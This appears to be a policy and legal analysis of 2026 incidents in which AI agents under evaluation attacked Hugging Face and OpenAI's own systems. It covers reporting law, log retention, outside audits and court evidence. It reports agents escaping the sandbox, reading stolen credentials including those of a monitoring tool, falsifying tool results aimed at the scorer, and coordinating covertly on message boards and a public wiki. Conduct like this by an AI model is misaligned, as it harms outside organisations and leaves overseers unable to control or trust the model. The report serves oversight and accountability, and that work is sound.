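The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used in areas the law lists, such as hiring and policing, or as safety components of regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, Article 19 requires their providers to keep those logs, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for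 the listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The EU's code of practice adds detail for the companies that sign it. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Contents of the report | Records to keep |
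|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system on the EU market | 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive cases | The first report may be incomplete | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a model that has systemic risk | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Documentation of the incident, with no fixed period |
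| EU code of practice | As for Article 55 | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Chain of events, model involved, root cause as far as known | Documentation of the incident, for five years |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The incident section sets no period for logs |
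| New York RAISE Act | The same definition as in SB 53 | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary | The incident section sets no period for logs |

To preserve evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The public will see little of what companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests but lets the state pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government (text at Counsel Stack, a legal database). CalMatters (2025) reports that the state may first redact whatever companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the office will publish a report about the incidents it has received.

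### Do the rules reach an unreleased model?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the state laws "arguably" did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three of these require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

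The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no injury results. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The case for deception has become stronger since July, when Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues have since found disguised commands and falsified tool results, which the agents meant for OpenAI's own scorer. The evaluation condition also seems to be met, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of the tester. OpenAI could reply that cheating is close to the behavior a hacking test invites.

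Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk offers some support for the opposite reading, since it lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control among the ways a model could cause mass harm, and the agents did both. But the definition also requires a material risk of harm on that scale, and a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that this incident didn't demonstrate one.

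Being unreleased doesn't exempt the model from SB 53. A company must state in its incident report whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature evidently expected such cases. According to the bill's digest, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer could therefore have to mention an intrusion in such a summary even if it didn't have to file an incident report. The RAISE Act could not have applied in July 2026 because it was not yet in force.

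The model's status is the main obstacle to applying the EU AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 applies once a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its internal research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The articles on high-risk systems fit even less well, because a model taking a hacking test is not a product in one of the areas the Act lists.

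GPT-5.6 Sol differs because it was commercially available. According to OpenAI's technical report, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could argue that the tested version, which had no classifiers and reduced safeguards, was not the version it sells. That argument seems weak because the duty attaches to the model, and removing the filters around a model doesn't make it a new one. The intrusion would still have to count as a serious incident, which requires serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests its drafters thought some intrusions would qualify.

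Even a clear duty to report must specify when the clock starts. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission around May 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on July 5 responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package registry. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face until July 20. The clock could start weeks earlier if "discovery" means having the evidence rather than understanding it. A fifteen-day deadline counted from the June alert would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the intrusion.

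Arnold and Llerena object to this whole design because a company may need the results of an investigation to know whether it must report, yet the report is meant to produce that information. They would instead require companies to report whatever would most change the public's or government's understanding of risk, including security failures that harm nobody. They would accept a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the company has contained the incident.

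### What to store, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers put some information in every incident report and keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

| Type of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every model, filter and other component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
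| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as temperature and seed | Training methods and data, evaluation results, a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, whether it needs a login | Calls and replies, errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before, during and after use |

A record of how the agent got access to a tool would have been valuable in the OpenAI case, because a log entry for a valid login looks the same whether the tester issued the credential or the agent found it in a public dataset.

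Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend it when an investigation needs more time, and keep logs longer where agents handle money, use people's accounts or encounter dangerous material. They do not set a number of days for the initial period, but cite as a model Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping customer data for 30 days by default and up to two years for violations of its usage policies.

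Thirty days would be far too short for evaluation logs. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first wrote a file to the package registry on April 20, three months before the company understood what had happened. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, so even the six months in Article 19 would have expired. The EU code's five-year period wouldn't have helped either, because it covers incident documentation, which exists only after someone notices the incident. Keeping logs for at least one year from every evaluation with tool access would have covered all the main cases of 2026. A year might still be too short for incidents that stay hidden longer, and nobody can count those yet.

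Containment can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised registry offline on July 5, it preserved the storage. On July 20 it reinstalled known compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster. This was necessary for security, but it erases any data not already copied. Before an incident, a developer should decide which disks and memory its responders will copy and who can delay a rebuild by an hour to allow this.

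Authorities can also order companies to preserve records, but an order protects only the records that still exist when it arrives. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

### Privacy and secrecy

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge serious obstacles to their proposal. Agent logs can include private messages, browsing histories and passwords. Privacy law or a contract may forbid a company to keep these logs, and some business customers have agreements that require the developer to store nothing. A company may also fear that a detailed log will be used against it in court. If so, a reporting law could encourage companies to log less. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that a duty triggered only by risk assessments would encourage companies to skip the assessments.

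The privacy objection is strong for customers' conversations but much weaker for a developer's own tests, because their prompts and fictional companies contain little private information about real people. However, if a test reaches systems outside its intended environment, its logs can capture real data. Anthropic's transcripts contain rows from a real company's database, and OpenAI's agents collected Hugging Face's credentials. Keeping those logs preserves evidence of the harm but also prolongs it, because they hold another copy of the stolen data. The affected organisation should know that this copy exists and have a say in who reads it.

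Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish their agents' traces. In this case, full publication would have exposed working exploits and valid credentials, but it would also have helped outside researchers, who were asking good questions within days. Waiting to publish until the vendor has fixed the flaws and the owners have replaced the credentials would remove most of the danger, but the traces would still expose personal data and trade secrets.

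Analysing the logs can leak them. Hugging Face first tried to examine the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, so the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company. An investigator can work the same way on a developer's premises and leave with only the findings. Secrecy is therefore a much better reason to restrict copying of the logs than to delete them.

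When access is restricted, the few people allowed to read the full record, such as regulators, may not be able to interpret it. Ezell and colleagues recommend partial public releases and regular reports on trends, so that a confidential investigation still leads to some public accountability.

### How the accounts changed

Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts quickly and then revised them. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach followed the revisions up to mid-August.

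| Question | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents reach customer data? | Hugging Face, July 16: still assessing | Hugging Face, July 27: five customer datasets |
| Did those datasets contain test answers? | Hugging Face, July 27: stronger wording about answer keys | Hugging Face, July 30: names and files suggested a connection to the tests |
| Which model worked alongside GPT-5.6 Sol? | OpenAI, July 21: an "even more capable pre-release model" | OpenAI, July 28: a research prototype never intended for release |
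| Did the agents use other services? | OpenAI, July 21: accounts on other services not mentioned | OpenAI, July 28: four accounts on four services |
| How did OpenAI find out? | OpenAI, July 21: its security team discovered the activity internally | OpenAI, August 26: an alert on July 19, then contact with Hugging Face |
| How does OpenAI describe the behaviour? | July 21: "hyperfocused" on solving the test | August 26: misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks |

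The last description comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. It resembles the change Anthropic made when it reconsidered Mythos 5.

The companies' accounts of the basic events were fairly stable. Both of Hugging Face's accounts include the malicious dataset, the stolen credentials and the movement between clusters. Most changes concerned who was involved, how far the intrusion reached and what it meant. Hugging Face also had to correct its account of the outside sandbox. ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved in the incident, and an unknown third party had set up the compromised software on the cloud service Modal under the name of another benchmark, CyberGym.

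The July 21 account of the discovery was more incomplete than false. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. The August report adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It also describes the earlier warnings. Readers of the first account could not have known that OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents.

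Some statements are accurate only when read narrowly. On July 28, OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report describes a separate run on July 19, in which agents using an internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra regained administrator access to OpenAI's package registry. The two statements are compatible because the July 19 run attacked OpenAI and the model was not due for release. But it would be wrong to read the first statement as saying that Astra's family wasn't involved in any incident.

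Dubach argues that revising a claim is a failure of reporting only if it is done silently. Both companies mostly handled revisions well, with dated updates. OpenAI put its updates above the July 21 text and left that text unchanged. This preserves the history, but someone who quotes only the original text will still call the prototype a pre-release model.

### Why "no evidence of access" is weaker than "no access"

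A company that writes "we found no evidence of access in the reviewed logs" is describing its search. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much readers can infer from this about whether access occurred.

Let p be the probability of access before the search, c the chance that the reviewed logs would contain a trace of it, and d the chance that reviewers would notice the trace. If reviewers never report access that didn't happen, the probability that it occurred even though they found nothing is:

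`p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)]`

Suppose p is 20%, the logs would capture 60% of such access, and reviewers would notice 90% of what the logs capture:

`0.2 × 0.46 / (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8) ≈ 0.10`

The search has only halved the probability. With logs that capture 99% and reviewers who notice 95%, it would fall to about 1.5%. The report could describe the result of either search in the same words, so a reader needs to know what the company searched.

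Hugging Face's findings illustrate the difference. The company found no bulk extraction from its database, and no database writes from the machines it examined. As Dubach notes, the first finding doesn't mean that nothing left the company, and the second covers only those machines. Hugging Face also found that no unauthorised software change had shipped. OpenAI's account adds that agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft change, which triggered an automated test that ran their code. Nobody merged the change, so Hugging Face's finding stands, but it would have been false to report that the agents changed no code.

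A finding also applies only to the dates searched. The actions Hugging Face recovered begin on July 9, but OpenAI's records show its agents using exposed tokens to create repositories and run web relays on Hugging Face on May 26. A search limited to July could not have found the May activity, though OpenAI has no evidence linking it to the July intrusion.

A logged denial is better evidence that an attempt failed than a lack of log entries, but it covers only that attempt. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, yet the agents still read one secret object that held 136 keys. A lack of entries is weakest as evidence where the agents could have interfered with the log. Inside OpenAI, for example, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

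### How to write the first report

A company that must report within 72 hours or 15 days will have to do so before it has read everything. OpenAI took 37 days from July 20 to publish its technical report. The revisions above suggest that a first report should separate what a named record confirms from what the writer infers. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face marked its account of the agents' motive as inference with the phrases "as far as we were able to infer" and "we believe".

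Dubach uses the labels confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. "Unknown" is too broad for a first report, because it covers both records that nobody has read yet and records that no longer exist. Only the unread records could still change the report. The example entry below separates the two. It uses the invented trace in which an agent ran a restore script while looking for a lost access code, and its other details are also invented.

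| Status | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent ran the restore script at 14:02:09 | Harness log, whose hash the auditor has held since the run ended |
| Confirmed | The container then received 48 kilobytes from an outside address | Network record from outside the container |
| Inferred, strong | The data came from a company's file server | The sizes and the testers' address match, although the clocks differ by 55 seconds |
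| Inferred, weak | The agent did not expect the script to contact a real company | Its recorded reasoning mentions no outside server |
| Not yet reviewed | Whether other runs made the same connection | Logs of 39 runs of the same test, with results due in five days |
| Requested, not received | Whether the agent's address appears in the company's login records | The company holds these records |
| No record | Whether the script changed other files in the container | The harness deleted the container when the run ended |
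| Searched, nothing found | Uploads from the container | One person read the container's full connection log from 14:00 to 14:05, which covers no other machine |

The entry should also give its version number, when it was written and the date of the next update. If the company's records later show a login, the testers would add a dated, corrected row and leave the original visible. The two confirmed rows already contain most of what SB 53 would require in its short description. Covering the "not yet reviewed" row would take one more sentence, from which the state would learn that the number of affected runs could rise from one to 40.

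## What do outside auditors need to see, and what have they been shown?

Most people who read about the 2026 incidents had to trust each company's description of its own logs. An outside auditor can check these descriptions, but the value of the check depends on which records the auditor sees and who chooses them.

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer. The International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use, require evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is reliable and relevant to the claim. Evidence is generally more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly or if it comes from a source independent of the audited company. For example, an auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance directly to the auditor, because a client could alter a letter sent through the client. When auditors use a company's own records,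 they have to consider whether the records are accurate and complete. If the company withholds important evidence that the auditor can't get elsewhere, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

A simple example shows why it matters who chooses the records. Suppose 40 of a developer's 1,000 evaluation runs contain an attempt to escape the sandbox, and an auditor has time to read 50 transcripts. If the auditor picks them at random, the chance of seeing at least one attempt is about 88%:

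`1 − (960/1000 × 959/999 × … × 911/951) ≈ 0.88`

If the developer picks them, the chance can be zero, even if all 50 transcripts are genuine and unaltered.

### Three kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Selected excerpts | That the quoted events are in the record | That the excerpts are genuine and representative, and that the missing context doesn't change their meaning |
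| Full transcripts, read on the developer's premises | What the record shows for those runs, including events the developer overlooked | That the collection contains every relevant run |
| Direct queries of log stores and models | How many runs are stored, which of them match the auditor's own search, and how the model behaves when rerun | That the log stores captured everything and nobody altered them earlier |

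An auditor can run direct queries without controlling the developer's systems, because the developer can provide a read-only account and log each query. But all three kinds of access reach only the developer's records, so the auditor also needs outside evidence equivalent to the bank's letter, such as server logs sent by the affected company. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could make a small comparison between the transcripts and an outside account. Hugging Face had reported cutting off the intruder on July 13, and the transcripts supported that date.

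### METR's terms at OpenAI

In late July 2026, just before its work at OpenAI began, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would ask what the agents did and how their training had led to it. METR then received much narrower access at OpenAI than it had proposed for these investigations.

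| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, plus the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | No such searches, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
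| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope of seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

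The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR's report therefore shouldn't be cited as confirmation of OpenAI's technical report, which came out the same day and which Wijk and colleagues had not seen beforehand.

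The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's staff assembled the datasets they asked for. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could use those models, raising the cap from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

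Assuming the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one search through all 1,300 would process 6.5 billion tokens. The investigators ran twelve such searches, which would have taken about 33 hours of a two-day visit at the original limit and just over three hours at the higher one.

OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could redact any other non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but they could publish only 30. They state that, apart from the unpublished excerpts and the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

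### What the second and third visits changed

METR originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of 150,000 message-board entries. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, much as a financial auditor would decline to give an opinion.

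On August 3, METR asked for broader datasets, but offered to continue without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because assembling the data would have taken a lot more time. OpenAI invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6 to study what they already had. The investigators decoded files that agents had shared, estimated when actions had happened, and began tracing messages to their senders. They better understood the agents' reasoning about ethical limits, but still couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

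The tracing also showed that most of the attack was missing from their transcripts. That was probably the most useful result of the second visit, because it led OpenAI to offer a much larger collection.

On the third visit, August 15 and 16, the investigators could see who had written and read each message, which let them work out how the large joint projects had developed. They also discovered that agents had falsified some tool results. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Ajeya Cotra of METR says the team learned only on its last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. A report published after the first visit could have described the attack but would have overstated how trustworthy the transcripts were.

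Six days still weren't enough. On the last visit, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis for three of the twelve searches, which covered joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks.

### The dispute over independence

The New York Times article in The Indian Express also quotes Buck Shlegeris as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He considers the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the causes. Shlegeris has a connection to the investigation, because he runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in it.

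Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects secrecy as an excuse for limited access. She points out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison supports giving auditors supervised access to OpenAI's logs, but it leaves open how much of what they find should become public.

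The terms also gave METR an incentive to be gentle. OpenAI could redact the report, and it decides whether to invite METR after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they knew a critical report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Refusing payment avoids the conflict of interest that financial auditors have with the clients who pay them, but METR still depends on good relationships with developers.

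In its defence, METR says that it stands by its conclusions, that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and set a strong precedent. According to the New York Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use what it learned to improve its support for future investigations.

The published findings support part of this defence. They include hundreds of agents attacking another company and dozens falsifying their own records, so OpenAI evidently did not use its redaction right to keep the report flattering. The agreed scope probably kept more from readers than the redactions did, because it excluded whole subjects. METR had good reasons to accept these terms in July 2026, when the likely alternative was no outside investigation. Those reasons will be weaker next time, because the developer will have had months to prepare better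 terms.

### METR's work at Anthropic

On September 9, Anthropic announced METR's investigation of its four incidents and described broader terms. The agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should let it examine whether the incidents were part of a pattern. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators.

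If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on November 4. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. The terms give good reason to expect more from this investigation than from the one at OpenAI, but they are not evidence about the incidents.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under several arrangements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had supplied additional non-public material, but METR still found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. So a reviewer can publicly disagree with a company it relies on for access.

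Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, and did neither. They say their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. But when a company can veto reviews, the published ones are hard to interpret as a set, because readers never learn about those the company blocked.

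Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

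METR published a longer study of the same subject alongside that review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that most informed METR's own conclusions about risk. The redacted material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR's conclusions rest on much better evidence than they would have without this access, but the redactions mean readers can check less of the reasoning, which the disclosure right at least allowed METR to tell them.

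A single company's logs can't show whether a problem is common across the industry. METR began to address that question in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

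### What outsiders learned from a public wiki

Sometimes outsiders can investigate without the developer's permission because the agents left records outside the developer's systems. collusion.wiki reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on an almost abandoned German-language wiki. The researchers published the posts with personal information removed, so anyone can check their analysis.

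The agents were doing a timed research task, usually with five questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited about 43 minutes, and then had about a minute for each later question. Many agents received the same questions, so an agent that had already seen the later ones could help the others prepare. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to post through their read access. They began posting links on May 24 and started coordinating in large numbers on June 16. Over the next seven days, they made about 13,000 edits.

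The wiki's access records are better evidence of where the agents came from than the agents' names, which anyone can choose. About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. Many other companies also use Azure, but OpenAI's page-reading tool usually requested the same page within minutes of an edit. Together, these records are strong evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models.

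Showing that OpenAI itself was running the agents is harder, since a customer could also have connected OpenAI's models to computers on Azure. The researchers point to the scale of the activity, more than 3,700 agent names over six weeks, and to visits by apparent OpenAI employees from June 21, a day before the agents stopped posting. The visits alone don't prove that the agents were OpenAI's, because OpenAI would probably also investigate a customer's agents. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, describes the wiki case as an incident that OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters reported it. This makes it much less likely that a customer was running the agents.

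The researchers couldn't see the agents' chain of thought and don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. The wiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, so some deleted pages are no longer available. OpenAI's logs could provide the missing information.

But the wiki provides evidence on whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, which METR could not investigate at OpenAI. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. The wiki corroborates this with records that OpenAI doesn't hold and can't redact. The collusion.wiki researchers believe that these agents were distinct from those that attacked Hugging Face, which would make the pattern broader. Auditors should therefore search public sites for traces of a developer's agents as well as ask the developer for logs.

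### Audits required by law

All the METR work described here was voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how involved third-party evaluators were in their catastrophic risk assessments, but does not require them to commission an audit. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

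The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. This power comes closest to the direct queries described above, but access to a model doesn't provide the logs of its past runs, so the Commission would have to request those separately. The power would also be hard to use on a research prototype like the one at OpenAI, because the Act excludes such models before release.

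In the US Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The Indian Express describes these as bipartisan proposals for independent oversight and for a way to shut down dangerous models. Such a law could end METR's dependence on invitations, but only if it also specifies who chooses the auditor and who sets the scope. A compulsory audit limited to transcripts the developer selects would still have the weakness shown in the calculation above.

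Voluntary terms may improve sooner. Jurkovic and colleagues note that Anthropic has since announced more access for independent evaluators than their own team had, and they expect future terms to differ.

### Grading three audit claims

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee, and the distinction would also suit AI audits. Reasonable assurance means the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that a claim is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

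In the invented test, an agent ran a restore script while looking for a lost access code. Suppose the testers ran this test 40 times, and three auditors each examine a different claim with different access.

| Claim | Access behind it | Grade | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other run contacted an outside server | Five transcripts chosen by the testers | No assurance | "The five transcripts we received mention no outside server." |
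| Agents ran the restore script in only 12 runs | All 40 transcripts, read at the testers' office, with the testers' own list of runs | Limited | "We found the script in 12 of the 40 transcripts, and nothing suggested that a run was missing." |
| Three runs downloaded a file from the company | The auditor's own query of the network logs for all 40 runs, and server logs that the company sent directly to the auditor | Reasonable | "Three runs downloaded the file, according to two independent sets of logs." |

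The second auditor could raise the grade by asking the model's provider how many runs it had served during the test. But the auditor couldn't have counted the downloads from the harness transcripts, because they don't record the script's network connections.

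## Would a court accept an evaluation log as evidence?

A court has to decide a case on whatever evidence the parties bring, whereas an auditor who sees too few records can decline to give an opinion. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI evaluation log is admissible, so a judge would have to apply rules written for other computer records. Under those rules, a US federal court would probably admit a well-kept harness log, and the parties would argue mostly about what it proves.

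Several kinds of lawsuit could depend on such a log. Lowenstein Sandler mentions breach of a platform's terms, unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US hacking law), and misrepresentation to people whom an agent tried to deceive.

Lawyers distinguish admissibility from weight. Evidence is admissible if the jury, or a judge sitting without one, may consider it, and its weight is how much it proves. In the invented trace of the lost access code, the company's server clock ran 55 seconds ahead of the testers' clock. A judge would be unlikely to exclude the server's log for that reason, but the log would carry little weight in a dispute about the order of two events a few seconds apart.

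US judges also apply a lower standard of proof to authenticity than to most other questions of admissibility. For most questions, including whether an expert's method is reliable, the party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets the requirement. Authenticity requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. A judge who suspects that someone edited a log may therefore have to admit it and let the jury decide.

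Some courts have confused these standards, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, has approved for public comment an amendment that would add the stricter standard to Rule 104(a).

### What the US federal rules require

| Rule | Requirement | Application to an evaluation log |
|---|---|---|
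| 401 and 403 | The evidence makes a fact that matters more or less probable, and unfair prejudice or confusion doesn't substantially outweigh its value | The log of the disputed run easily qualifies. Logs of other tests may confuse a jury more than they help |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result | An engineer explains how the harness writes its logs |
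| 902(13) | A qualified person certifies this in writing | The engineer may not need to appear in court to authenticate the log |
| 902(14) | A qualified person certifies that a copy matches the original data, normally by comparing hashes | The copy in court is the same as the stored file |
| 803(6) | A business made the record routinely, at or near the time, from the information of someone with knowledge | Staff notes need this exception more than automatic entries do |
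| 702 | An expert applies reliable methods to sufficient facts | Someone explains what the log implies about the model |
| Civil Rule 37(e) | A party took reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for expected litigation | The court can impose remedies if the log is gone |

An evaluation log contains several kinds of result, so the meaning of "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) depends on what a party offers the log to prove. If the party offers it only to prove what the model wrote, the harness must have copied the text accurately, but the text need not be true. If the party offers the scorer's verdict to prove that the model broke into a server, the scorer must be accurate as well.

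*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes criticism that the rule mixes up authentication and reliability. It also describes a warning from the committee's Reporter that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate. A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that the log is a genuine product of the harness, but the other side can still argue that the information in it is unreliable.

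A hash match under Rule 902(14) establishes even less if someone computed the first hash only when the lawsuit began.

A party may also offer only a favourable excerpt, such as one line of reasoning that a developer quotes from a long transcript. Rule 106 lets the other side introduce any other part of the record that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. The rule can't help if the harness never kept the rest, as with the output that Inspect cuts by default.

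### Machine output, model-written text and hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. US courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person, so courts commonly hold that output a machine produces by itself isn't hearsay.

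In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a defendant accused of illegally re-entering the United States claimed that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a pin at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The federal appeals court held that the pin wasn't hearsay if the software had placed and labelled it automatically, but would have been if a person had done so. The court treated possible software errors as a question of authentication.

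By the same reasoning, exit codes, byte counts and automatic timestamps in an evaluation log aren't hearsay. A label that a tester typed, such as "network isolated", is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that the network was isolated.

Text written by a language model is harder to classify because it reads like testimony. Suppose an agent's final answer is "I deleted the records", and a party offers this to prove that the records are gone. Furman thinks the hearsay rule likely does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. If so, the opponent cannot object to the sentence as hearsay, even though it could easily be false. It is better to offer the sentence only as proof that the model wrote it, and to prove the deletion from the server's records.

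A log can also contain statements by real people. If an agent opened an email in which a software maintainer complained of losing a day's work, the email is hearsay when offered to prove that loss, even if the harness copied it perfectly. The prompt is usually easier to admit, because a party can offer it to show what the testers told the model, whether or not what they said was true.

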